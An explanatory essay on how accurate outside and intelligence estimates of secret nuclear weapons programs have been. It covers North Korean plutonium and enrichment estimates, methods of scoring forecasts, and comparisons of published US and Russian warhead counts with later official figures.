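# How accurate open-source estimates of secret weapons programs have been, and what that means for AI

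## How does an outsider estimate a secret weapons program?

An open-source estimate is an outsider's judgment about a secret program, based on evidence that is public or for sale. Think tanks, academics and private analysts have for decades published estimates of how many warheads a country holds, whether a new building is a plant for bomb material, and how far a missile can fly. Intelligence agencies estimate the same things, but they can also use spies, intercepts and classified imagery. Outsiders have recently begun to judge AI programs in a similar way, from chip purchases and the power supply of data centers. The accuracy of past weapons estimates is one indication of how reliable such judgments are.

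The definition of an "open" source is not fully settled. Ashdown (2022), in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, notes that leaked data sells for small sums online, and that some civil society groups treat it as open while others forbid its use. Anyone may buy satellite images, but access in practice depends on price, skill and sometimes personal connections.

Open-source estimates also draw on government information. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994), an early and detailed outside estimate, relies on unnamed American officials for many points, including the length of a reactor shutdown in 1989. It also relies on officials of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities for diversion to weapons. So an outside figure that matches a government one is not always independent of it.

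### Who makes the estimates

The best-known warhead counts come from the Federation of American Scientists in Washington, whose analysts tally each country's weapons and the missiles, aircraft and submarines that could carry them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes an account of the world's nuclear forces in its yearbook. Two of the Federation's analysts, Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda, have written that account for years, so the two organizations' numbers are nearly a single estimate. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London covers armed forces more broadly, including missiles, in its annual *Military Balance*.

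Other groups watch sites and materials more than arsenals. David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, also in Washington, specializes in estimating how much bomb material a country could have made. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, founded in 1989, describes itself in *CNS Expands with New Vermont Office* (2025) as the largest American nongovernmental organization devoted only to nonproliferation research and training. The center will continue under Middlebury, although its longtime host, the Middlebury Institute, is closing its degree programs. Open Nuclear Network works from Vienna. The website 38 North and the news service NK News follow North Korea.

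Some of these outsiders are hobbyists. Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* reports a count of 17 major groups or players tracking illicit nuclear work around the world, and profiles a coin dealer in Tennessee who, working from home, has made one of the most detailed maps of North Korea.

In North Korea the IAEA is largely an outsider too. It has had no access to the country since 2009, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). In November 2026 its director general told the agency's board that North Korea had expanded an older plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. Zwirko (2026), in *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*, notes that NK News's own research service had reported the work in September. The agency's account supports the private analysts' report,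 but less strongly than an inspection would, because the agency was also relying on overhead imagery.

### What they work from

Outsiders rely mostly on satellite images. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) reports that around 2010, the best affordable commercial images had a resolution of close to one meter, enough to spot an aircraft on a runway but not to tell its type. Several companies now sell images at 25 centimeters or better. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. An analyst can compare two radar passes over the same spot to find ground disturbed between them, such as a road that heavy trucks have used, even when an ordinary photograph shows no sign of the traffic.

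In *Nuclear Safety Under Strain*, a study of North Korean sites for Open Nuclear Network, Shin, Bergner and colleagues (2026) caution, however, that imagery cannot normally show the condition of equipment inside a building or how much material the building holds.

Propaganda sometimes supplies missing information, because governments like to show off their weapons and analysts can study the background. Kristensen used a short Chinese state television video of a military exercise to find an unknown missile training area, where inflatable domes covered new silos under construction. Within a month, other researchers, including Korda, had found three more fields, with room for 320 silos, by looking for the same kind of dome. David Schmerler of the James Martin Center used objects visible in the room to measure the first nuclear device North Korea displayed and to locate the building it stood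 in. The next warhead photograph showed an otherwise empty room, but outsiders don't know whether his work was the reason.

For the more open nuclear states, outsiders also rely heavily on budget papers, treaty disclosures and freedom-of-information requests. Trade records can expose a program that buys abroad. Albright cites press reports of stainless steel tanks from Japan for North Korea's plutonium plant, but warns that the country imports little and that there is less trade evidence for it than there was for Iraq. Seismometers around the world record underground nuclear tests, which gives a rough location and size for each test, although the conversion from shaking to explosive power depends on the depth of the explosion and the rock around it.

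Defectors can describe things that cameras can't capture, but it is often hard for outsiders to check how much a defector was in a position to know. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, by Cochran and Paine, begins with a defector from 1994 who said he was the son-in-law of North Korea's prime minister. Governments also occasionally invite outsiders in. Between 2004 and 2010, a Stanford University delegation that included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, repeatedly visited North Korea. Its members read the dials in the control room of the Yongbyon reactor.

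### Five questions in one

An estimate may answer any of five questions: whether the program exists, where it is, how large it is, what it can do, and what it is for. Analysts often combine the answers, even though an analyst can be right about one and wrong about another.

Anyone can look up the street-level location of Kangson, a site near Pyongyang, but Shin and colleagues still list it as a suspected uranium plant, so its location is more certain than its function. Outsiders count or calculate a program's size in centrifuges, kilograms or warheads.

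Estimates of capability are another kind of claim, and are usually conditional. Park and Glaser (2024), at Princeton University, modeled North Korea's newer and larger reactor and found that it could make 48 to 82 grams of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts a bomb's explosion, if its operators replaced all the fuel at once. They estimated that this would supply two to four new boosted warheads each year, up to a total of 88 to 150. Their estimate leaves open whether the operators have used the reactor this way.

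A program's purpose is often the hardest thing for an outsider to judge, because the same machines can serve civilian and military ends. After North Korea revealed a centrifuge plant, 38 North's *Challenges Posed by North Korea's Weapon-Grade Uranium and Weapon-Grade Plutonium* (2012) could not establish whether the plant was meant to make reactor fuel, uranium for bombs, or both at different times.

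### From a building to bomb material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Producing either requires large, specialized plants, so outsiders usually estimate the amount of material first and then work out how many bombs it could make.

Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the part that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in chains of centrifuges called cascades. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons use about 90 percent. From above, a centrifuge hall is a large, plain building, and analysts identify it by comparing it with other halls. In *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, Burkhard and Bridges (2025) compared a new building there, 117 meters by 45, with the main hall at Kangson, 115 by 48. They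 also noted six cooling units like those once visible at an older enrichment plant, a likely power supply, and heavy fencing. Each clue raised the odds that the building was an enrichment plant. They did not estimate its output because they did not know how good the centrifuges would be.

In September 2026 the IAEA judged that a new enrichment building at Yongbyon could hold up to 28 cascades of centrifuges. It used satellite images and photographs from North Korean state media, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The estimate covers only how many cascades would fit in the building. Their output of enriched uranium also depends on the centrifuges themselves and on what the operators set them to produce.

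Missing information of this kind can matter more than everything else in an estimate. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) estimated that North Korea had 240 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium under one scenario and 100 under another, and said it most needed to know the size of the centrifuge program.

Plutonium is easier to estimate from outside because the reactor that makes it gives off heat, and satellites can detect signs of that heat. The plutonium forms when ordinary uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons. It builds up roughly in step with the heat, which is proportional to the number of atoms the reactor splits. Workers later remove the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically in another plant.

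### One small reactor, worked through

The older of Yongbyon's two main reactors is the usual textbook case. Its common name, the "5 megawatt" reactor, refers to electricity. For plutonium the figure that matters is heat, which is several times larger. Albright gives this formula for a year's production:

plutonium in kilograms = P × C × 365 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000

P is the reactor's heat output in megawatts. C is the capacity factor, roughly the share of the year the reactor runs at full power. The 0.9 is the number of grams of weapons-grade plutonium this type of reactor makes for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day.

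Take 25 megawatts and a capacity factor of 70 percent. Then 25 × 0.7 × 365 × 0.9 comes to about 5,750 grams, or 5.7 kilograms a year. With 20 megawatts and 50 percent, the answer is 3.3 kilograms. To turn kilograms into bombs, divide by the amount that each bomb needs, which outsiders do not know either. A range of 2 to 6 kilograms gives this:

| Reactor assumption | Plutonium per year | Bombs at 2 kg each | Bombs at 4 kg each | Bombs at 6 kg each |
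|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 megawatts, 70% | 5.7 kg | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 20 megawatts, 50% | 3.3 kg | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

All the inputs look reasonable. The power differs by a factor of 1.25, the running time by 1.4 and the plutonium per bomb by 3. Multiplied together, these differences give a factor of 5.25, enough to move the estimate from half a bomb a year to almost three.

Albright reported estimates of the reactor's power ranging from 20 to 30 megawatts and used the midpoint, 25. The reactor's director later gave the Stanford visitors the same number, and the control-room dials matched it (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016, *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework*). The 0.9 figure can vary by up to 10 percent. The table also leaves out the plutonium lost in chemical separation, which Albright estimated at about 10 percent.

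Running time is less certain. Albright thought the reactor could probably run at most 80 percent of the time, which would yield 6.6 kilograms a year. He used 60 percent for his projections because commercial reactors of this type had averaged about that.

Analysts now follow the reactor's operation mainly through its cooling water. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) calls warm water entering the Kuryong River "a signature of reactor operations". Burkhard and Bridges also look for steam and, in winter, for melted snow around the outlet. The IAEA (2023) took warm discharge from the newer reactor as a sign that its chain reaction had started.

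But running water is a better sign of whether a reactor is on than of how much power it is producing, and it does not explain why a reactor has stopped. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) interprets a halt in the flow in May 2024 as a likely refueling, whereas the IAEA, as Burkhard and Bridges report, placed the refueling shutdown in August. Earlier, overhead images seemed to show the reactor switching on and off many times in the run that began in 2005, but when the Stanford visitors asked the director about this, he denied it and said that power had dropped only for planned inspections.

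The reactor's history suggests that both cases in the table are realistic, and that annual production can fall below the low one. Braun and colleagues think the fuel loaded at the start of 2003 and removed in March 2005 probably yielded 10 to 14 kilograms, or roughly 4.5 to 6.4 a year. The reactor was idle for several of the years between then and its restart in August 2013, and produced nothing in that time. After the restart it ran intermittently and at low power, and they judged that its fuel held less than 6 kilograms by the end of 2015, or under 2.6 a year.

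The last input, the amount of plutonium in each bomb, adds the most uncertainty to the estimate. The U.S. Department of Energy has said that 4 kilograms can be enough, while the IAEA's figure is 8. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) compared the two and showed that one batch of 25 to 30 kilograms makes seven bombs at 4 kilograms each but only three at 8. Part of such a gap may depend on whether a figure counts the plutonium in the finished device or all the plutonium needed to build it. Albright notes that a builder may need about twice as much as ends up in the device, because some is lost at each manufacturing step, though most of that is recoverable. Skilled designers can also use less, which is why the table goes down to 2 kilograms.

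Multiplying all the extremes together overstates the uncertainty, because it assumes that every input is off in the same direction at once. If the three errors are independent, and each range is about equally likely to contain the true value, the combined range shrinks to roughly 0.7 to 2.3 bombs a year. The top of that range is still a little over three times the bottom. Nearly all of the spread comes from uncertainty about the bomb design, so better pictures of the river would hardly narrow it. The errors also do not average out over time. If the reactor produces 20 megawatts rather than 25, every year's estimate is too high by the same proportion.

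Published estimates also depend on their assumptions. *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2005*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security in October 2005, estimated that North Korea had 15 to 38 kilograms of separated plutonium, enough for 3 to 9 weapons at 4 to 5 kilograms each. In May of that year, Carnegie had estimated 8 to 11 weapons. The estimates differed partly because the Institute assumed that North Korea had not yet separated the plutonium from the fuel it had just unloaded, while Carnegie's total included a 2005 batch.

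Both estimates counted the weapons that the plutonium *could* make, rather than the weapons that had been built. North Korea has since added uranium from its centrifuges, so anyone estimating its warheads today has to combine two uncertain stocks and then guess how much of each has gone into bombs. Albright (2023) acknowledges in *North Korean Nuclear Weapons Arsenal* that all such estimates have "relatively large uncertainties". In Seoul in April 2026, the IAEA's director general put the arsenal at "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026).

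## How is an estimate scored, and what have systematic studies found?

Scoring an estimate means comparing it with evidence that emerges later, such as a declassified figure, an inspection, a defector's account or a captured archive. The measure of accuracy depends on the kind of claim.

To score claims that something exists, we count hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a real program, site or stock that the analyst reported. A miss is a real one that the analyst left out or judged much too small. A false alarm is a reported one that did not exist or that the analyst judged much too large. A fair score needs both misses and false alarms, because an analyst who reports every suspicious building will miss less but raise more false alarms.

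Estimates of quantities are usually scored by percentage error, which is the estimate minus the true figure, divided by the true figure. In 1957 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. It had four, according to Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), a survey of six decades of nuclear forecasts. The top of that forecast was 12,400 percent too high. An underestimate can never be more than 100 percent too low, so averaging percentage errors gives overestimates too much weight. Ratios avoid this because guessing 500 when the truth is 4 and guessing 4 when the truth is 500 are both off by a factor of 125.

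Timing errors are measured in years, and their size depends on which forecast date the scorer uses. In 1948 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets would have their first bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably by mid-1953. It repeated those dates in August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. The error was nearly four years for the probable date and less than one for the earliest date. An agency can also predict a program's general course correctly and still get the timing wrong. WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides* reports that American agencies projected the program's broad path accurately for decades, then failed to foresee a few months of very fast progress.

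Discovery is measured by detection lag, the time from the start of work at a secret site to its first correct public identification. For governments, the lag ends when they privately find the site. Historians quoted in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* say American intelligence discovered Israel's reactor complex at Dimona in late 1960, at least two years after excavation began. The delay was more than five years if counted from Israel's secret decision to create a weapons option. The historians think the delay mattered because early pressure on the foreign suppliers, France and Norway, might have ended the project.

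Estimates that come with probabilities need another method. If an analyst gives a building a 70 percent chance of being a centrifuge plant and it turns out to be a warehouse, she may have judged badly or been unlucky. The usual solution is to pool many judgments and check whether the things she called 70 percent likely were true about 70 percent of the time. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) explains that this is hard in national security because important events are rare, officials seldom state their uncertainty explicitly, and many of the most important judgments are classified.

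### What counts as the right answer

Later revelations differ in quality. The best is a figure that a government has declassified from its own records and auditors have checked against the physical stock. An inspection comes next, if inspectors can take samples, read operating logs and question staff. Captured archives can be nearly as good, though they may be incomplete or contain lies that officials told their superiors. Defectors usually know only part of a program. An unverified declaration is the weakest evidence, because the government making it decides what to leave out.

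Even an inspection can come too late. After Israeli aircraft destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria removed signs of its purpose before IAEA inspectors could arrive, as Hansen recounts in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* (2011).

Some programs have never been officially revealed. Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, so a scorer has to compare estimates with the consensus among scholars. In 1988 East German military intelligence reported that Israel had exactly 20 warheads, but there is no official figure to check that against.

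Scorers can also disagree about what an estimate meant. In 1966 a National Intelligence Estimate, the formal joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, named India as the next country likely to go nuclear. India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974, but did not declare itself a nuclear weapon state until 1998. Yusuf marks the estimate as correct. Jonas Schneider's 2020 book chapter *Predicting Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* treats it as an overestimate, because the agencies expected India to build the bomb soon and had no evidence that its leaders wanted an arsenal.

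### Programs that never come to light

A program that is never discovered can't be counted as a miss. Suppose a country builds ten secret sites. Outsiders find six, inspectors later reveal two more, and the last two stay hidden. The outsiders' recorded detection rate is six out of eight, or 75 percent, but the true rate is 60 percent. The number of known misses is therefore a minimum. False alarms can also go uncounted, because it is difficult to prove that a building was never a weapons plant, and analysts may go on calling it "suspected" for decades.

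Publicity has the opposite effect. Alexander Bollfrass, who has compared the records of several Cold War intelligence agencies, argues in an article for Good Authority that legislative inquiries and news investigations expose failures but rarely show the ordinary correct judgments around them. Governments also choose which old estimates to release. Schneider found 12 declassified American assessments of the worldwide spread of nuclear weapons, but only two date from 1976 to 1991, and nobody outside government knows how many others the agencies wrote.

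A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. In 1982 and 1995, the United States learned that India was preparing nuclear tests, and India called them off after learning that a test would cause trouble with Washington. A scorer who only checked whether a test took place would record two false alarms, although the preparations were real. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes another standard, whether the analysis made a difference to a decision maker, and such warnings score better on it.

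### How often governments were right

Bollfrass reported the most favorable results. For his 2017 Princeton doctoral dissertation, he searched government archives and filed declassification requests to compare how American, British, West German and East German intelligence had judged other countries' nuclear programs. He calculated that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, with the Americans somewhat ahead, and that the continental European agencies' estimates were wrong half the time.

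Estimates of Israel's atomic program differed widely. British intelligence judged in 1961 that the program had a partly military purpose. As late as 1985, West German intelligence told a minister that it had not yet found proof of Israeli nuclear weapons, although the press had reported them. The East German security ministry's best sources on the subject were its contacts inside the West German government, so agreement between the two German services was weak confirmation.

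Hansen, who produced national estimates on nuclear issues during a long government career, also judges American intelligence to be "on target more often than not". He reviews cases without scoring them numerically, and the results are mixed. Before India's first test, in May 1974, the agencies had put the chance of a test over the next several years at about even, and that spring they mistook drilling at the test site for a search for water or oil. They detected India's preparations for tests in 1982 and 1995 but missed those in 1998, when India worked at night, hid the site under camouflage netting and returned its vehicles to the same parking places each morning. After India tested that May, they correctly expected Pakistan to test in response.

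A high rate of correct answers can partly reflect easy questions. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored American assessments of whether particular countries had, or would come to have, nuclear weapons ambitions. He used National Intelligence Estimates from 1957 to 1966 and found 199 judgments clear enough to test. Another 54 were too vague, because they relied on words like "could" or "might". Close to 80 percent of the testable ones were correct. The percentages in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* convert into these counts:

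| Period | Predicted yes, correct | Predicted yes, wrong (false alarm) | Predicted no, correct | Predicted no, wrong (miss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 14 | 18 | 7 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 43 | 8 | 92 | 13 |

Of the 156 correct judgments, 99 were predictions that a country would not pursue the bomb. Some of those were easy, including one each for Albania and Hungary. The score also depends on which history of weapons programs is used. When Miller substituted another scholar's list of which countries had pursued weapons and when, the rate fell to 75.3 percent.

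The improvement after 1958 is much larger than that uncertainty. In 1957–58 the estimates treated 14 events as certain, and 43 percent of them happened. In the 1960s they treated 31 events as certain, and 94 percent happened. Miller also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25. The score for countries the agencies had marked as priority targets improved from 0.52, about twice as bad as always answering "50 percent", to 0.065.

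Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. He doubts that the reconnaissance satellites introduced in 1959 explain it, because they mostly photographed countries other than the American allies on which the estimates improved. Pictures of India's nuclear facilities were little help in judging what its leaders intended. Schneider credits people on the ground. The State Department asked its missions for more political reporting after an internal review found it thin, and most of the countries of concern were Western ones where the United States had many contacts. Both explanations are discouraging for outsiders who have satellite images but no diplomats in the country.

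### Exaggeration or underestimation?

Bollfrass found that underestimates of a country's nuclear progress have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He regards the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war as a major exception. This ratio covers only the wrong estimates, so most estimates could still have been correct. For example, if 55 estimates in a thousand were wrong, a ratio of ten to one would mean 50 underestimates, 5 overestimates and 945 correct estimates.

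Schneider reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the direction of error. He compared the 12 declassified assessments, written between 1957 and 1991, with what scholars now know about each country. Eight strongly overestimated how many states would pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, usually within ten years. Three slightly underestimated it, and one had no net error. None was right about every country. He counted only firm predictions, such as "will" or "is likely to", and excluded statements about what a country "could" do.

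One objection is that gloomy forecasts frighten governments into stopping the spread of weapons, which makes the forecasts look wrong afterward. Schneider reports that his results stayed the same after he controlled for this.

His explanation is that analysts who lacked evidence of a government's intentions relied on its technical capability instead. In 1974 American agencies had "no reliable information" about Taiwan's nuclear plans, yet judged that Taiwan would probably build the bomb by the mid-1980s. In 1982 they judged an Argentine facility useful in practice only for making nuclear explosives, which Argentina never sought. The agencies' senior review body concluded in 1985 that such predictions had tended to follow straight-line projections of how soon a country could make enough material for a bomb.

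Much of the disagreement between Schneider and Bollfrass comes from scoring different things. Schneider scored forecasts of how many countries would want and get the bomb. Bollfrass also scored judgments about what known programs had already done, which are easier to get right because they don't require predicting a political decision. Schneider also gave each document one overall verdict, whereas counting judgments separately includes all the routine ones.

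That choice can make a large difference. Suppose an estimate covers 20 countries and predicts that three will build the bomb and 17 will not. If only one of the three does, and none of the 17 do, the estimate is right about 18 countries, or 90 percent, but it predicted three times as many new nuclear states as there were. Something similar seems to have happened with the real estimate of 1974, which Miller's appendix scores as 89 percent correct and Schneider includes among the overpredictions.

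The bias a study finds also depends on the period it covers. Miller counted 18 false alarms and 4 misses in the 1950s, then 8 false alarms and 13 misses in the 1960s. A study that begins in 1957 and one that begins in 1960 could therefore report opposite biases from the same series of documents.

Bollfrass's findings are harder to reconcile with those of the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount. In *Misunderestimation*, a 2006 conference paper that became a 2014 journal article, they examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted nuclear weapons. They found far more overestimates than underestimates or correct estimates, and blamed mainly policy-related causes and, to a lesser extent, culture and organization. They found so few correct estimates partly because they studied only states that had tried, which excluded easy cases like Albania.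 That choice of cases doesn't explain the direction of the errors, since they too were judging how far programs had progressed. Some of the difference may come from the 1950s, which Bollfrass's ten-to-one ratio leaves out. The rest is unresolved, so neither study is a safe basis for adjusting a new estimate up or down.

### Which programs are easier to judge

Bollfrass also looked for conditions that went with better or worse estimates, and found four.

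Agencies judged large, complex programs less accurately than small ones, and were more likely to mischaracterize a program that also produced nuclear energy. Collecting more information did not seem to make up for the complexity. Hansen, however, says small secret programs are harder to monitor because they lack the big plants and other visible signs of the Soviet effort. These claims can both be true, because a large program is easier to find but has more parts to misunderstand.

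International inspections helped, because a country under inspection has more trouble hiding secret work alongside its civilian program. Intelligence tended to be better under stricter IAEA inspection rules, even where inspectors only checked the accounts of declared facilities.

Estimates tended to be less accurate for programs that relied on imports, which is surprising because foreign purchases should leave evidence. British and American intelligence were watching A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who later ran a nuclear smuggling network, when he was still buying equipment for Pakistan, but they underestimated the country's progress. One possible reason is that a country can skip steps that analysts expect to take years by buying what it needs abroad.

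Public commitments were informative mainly because they showed which restrictions a government refused to accept. Analysts treated those refusals as clues to the options it wanted to keep, and did not simply believe promises to abstain. Bollfrass (2022), in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, found similar clues when he compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina. He also found that the agencies did not habitually inflate the risk of proliferation unless they expected an arms race. But knowing what a government wants is not enough to tell how quickly it can succeed. Pakistan and North Korea were open about wanting the bomb, and American intelligence still underestimated their ability to build it.

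### The missing scorecard for outsiders

All these scores belong to governments. No one appears to have built a comparable dataset of estimates by think tanks, academics and private analysts.

The closest thing to a systematic study of these estimates is Yusuf's survey, which covers independent experts as well as intelligence agencies. Yusuf concludes that forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons were on the whole far more pessimistic than events justified, and that the independent experts were more pessimistic than the agencies. In 1966, for example, the British analyst Leonard Beaton named eight countries that could join the nuclear club between 1975 and 1985. Only two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, ever built weapons. Beaton also thought the number of potential nuclear states could reach 32 by 1995. Schneider counts ten states that have ever acquired an arsenal.

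Four years earlier, Beaton and his co-author John Maddox had been more hopeful. They wrote that India, Sweden, Israel and Canada could build the bomb but had chosen not to, and they expected that restraint to last, which proved correct for Sweden and Canada but not for India and Israel.

Some of the most pessimistic outside estimates are difficult to score. In 1960 the National Planning Association, a private American group, listed 12 countries that could make a few plutonium weapons within five years. By the end of 1965 only two of them, France and China, had tested a bomb, and China's first device used uranium. But the list concerned what countries were able to do, so the lack of tests by the other ten does not prove it wrong.

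Yusuf's narrative survey draws on English-language literature and declassified American documents, and it contains no hit rate or average error for outsiders' estimates. It also deals mostly with forecasts of what governments would decide years later. Analysts who count warheads or identify a building from its cooling units make a different kind of claim, whose accuracy has to be checked program by program.

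## How close have outsiders come on warheads and bomb material?

Outsiders have their best record on the United States, which has several times declassified the size of its nuclear stockpile after outsiders had published an estimate. The stockpile consists of the warheads in military custody and excludes retired ones awaiting dismantlement.

### The American stockpile

In May 2010 the Obama administration announced that the US stockpile had stood at 5,113 warheads in September 2009. Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris had estimated 5,200 in February 2009, an error of 87, as Kristensen noted in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*. Three later releases allow the same comparison. Kristensen's *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified* covers the first, and the Federation of American Scientists covers the other two in *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores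 US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* and *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*.

| Outside estimate (when published) | Official figure (as of) | Error of the estimate | Error from repeating the last official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,200 (February 2009) | 5,113 (September 2009) | +1.7% | no recent figure |
| 4,650 (before the 2014 release) | 4,804 (September 2013) | −3.2% | +6.4% |
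| 3,800 (early 2021) | 3,750 (September 2020) | +1.3% | +1.9% |
| 3,708 (2023, repeated in 2024) | 3,748 (September 2023) | −1.1% | +0.05% |

The Federation has since given a smaller error for 2009, writing in *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* that its estimate was 13 warheads off. But Kristensen put the error at 87 in 2010, and the Federation's *Size of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Remains Classified* also records the February 2009 estimate as 5,200.

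The estimates and official counts in the table have slightly different dates. The February 2009 estimate came seven months before the official count, while the stockpile was shrinking. If the stockpile shrank at the average rate of the next four years, about 77 warheads a year, the true number in February was closer to 5,160 and the error was about half as large. In the later cases, the stockpile was changing too slowly for a few months to matter much.

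Official hints explain much of this accuracy. In 1996 the Department of Energy published stockpile figures for 1945 to 1994. In 2004 officials announced that they would cut the 2001 stockpile "nearly in half", and they reached that goal in December 2007. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, from the Indian disarmament group CNDP, reproduces Norris and Kristensen's table of world arsenals. The table lists 10,527 American warheads for 2001, one more than the government later disclosed. A match that close suggests that they had official data. Half of 10,527 is about 5,264, so they had to do little more than halve their 2001 figure to get to 5,200.

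The 2013 estimate was based partly on an email from a senior official, Donald Cook, who told the analysts that the stockpile had fallen by "approximately 85%" since 1967. The stockpile was 31,255 warheads in 1967, so an 85 percent reduction would leave 4,688. But any reduction between 84.5 and 85.5 percent rounds to 85, so the stockpile could have been anywhere from about 4,530 to 4,845. The official figure was within that range. The analysts' estimate was too low because they thought the military had retired 154 more warheads than it had.

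For the last two comparisons, the Federation had recent official totals to start from (3,822 for 2017 and 3,750 for 2020). Copying the last official figure would have been less accurate than the Federation's estimate in 2013 and slightly less accurate in 2020, but more accurate in 2023, when the stockpile had changed by only two warheads. The table is good evidence that outsiders can keep a known total up to date for a few years, but much weaker evidence that they could work out an unknown total from scratch.

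They did worse on retired warheads. In early 2021 the Federation estimated that 1,750 were awaiting dismantlement, and the government then disclosed about 2,000. In 2024 Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimated 1,336, a third too low, as the government again disclosed about 2,000. The analysts had expected dismantling to continue at about its earlier pace of 300 a year, but it slowed, and in 2023 the United States took apart only 69. Their estimate of the total inventory, which includes both stockpiled and retired warheads, was 5,044. That was about 12 percent too low, even though their stockpile figure was almost exactly right.

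### The Soviet arsenal, and Russia's today

Outsiders had no official total for the Soviet arsenal. In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said that it had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, relaying a New York Times report, put that at 12,000 more than generally believed. The usual estimate of about 33,000 was therefore 27 percent too low. Mikhailov also said that Russia had more than 1,200 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, over twice the common estimate.

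The uranium error affected policy. President George H. W. Bush had announced a deal to buy 500 tons of the Russian uranium, apparently believing this was most of the supply, when it was less than half.

Mikhailov stated his numbers as a minister, but Russia did not publish records to support them. Later outside estimates cannot confirm them, because outsiders seem to have adopted his peak figure. In Norris and Kristensen's table, the Soviet total jumps from 39,197 in 1985 to exactly 45,000 in 1986, then falls in round thousands every year.

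One likely reason for the miss is that outsiders can count missile silos and submarines much more easily than bombs, shells and short-range missiles in storage. *Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium 1996* (Albright, Berkhout and Walker, 1997) noted that arms treaties had revealed the size of the American and Soviet long-range arsenals, but that no nuclear state had published how many tactical weapons or stored redundant warheads it had.

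That is still the hardest part of the Russian count. In March 2026 U.S. Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, released an estimate of about 4,600 Russian warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* describes it as the command's first disclosure of this kind. The previous official American estimate of Russia's total, from 2012, was 4,000 to 6,500, according to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings September 2023*.

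The release allows a comparison with what outsiders believed beforehand, as *Russian nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) recorded it, and with the revised count in Kristensen, Korda and colleagues' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026):

| Russian warheads | Outside estimate, 2025 | Strategic Command, March 2026 | Outside estimate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range (strategic) | 2,832 | 2,600 | 2,606 |
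| Shorter-range | 1,477 | up to 2,000 | 1,794 |
| Total | 4,309 | about 4,600 | 4,400 |

The 2025 total was only 6 percent below the command's, partly because two larger differences offset each other. The long-range figure was 9 percent higher than the command's, and the shorter-range figure was as much as 26 percent lower. Kristensen and colleagues say that the command's total led them to raise their shorter-range estimate, so the closer agreement in 2026 does not independently confirm their estimate. The command's figure is also an estimate, which Russia has not confirmed.

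Mark Schneider (2024), in *The 2024 Edition of the Federation of American Scientists' Report*, argues that outside estimates of Russia's arsenal may be far too low. He is a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, not the Jonas Schneider who scored forecasts of nuclear spread. The Federation estimated that year that Russia had 5,580 warheads, including retired ones. He thinks this figure is possible, but that Russia could also have at least twice as many.

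Part of his case is that the Federation estimates how many warheads each missile carries mainly from treaty declarations more than 30 years old, and assumes that new missiles carry no more than the ones they replace. For one submarine missile the Federation assumed four warheads, while the manufacturer's statements imply at least nine. American inspectors have not visited Russian bases since March 2020, so he believes Russia could have loaded extra warheads in secret.

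Kristensen and colleagues agree that Russia could deploy more warheads, by their estimate up to 60 percent more. The disagreement is over whether it has done so. In January 2025 the State Department reported "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty limits during 2024, although it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number. This makes a large secret increase less likely, at least through 2024. Russia stopped supplying data under the treaty in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026, so outside estimates of long-range warheads will probably become less accurate.

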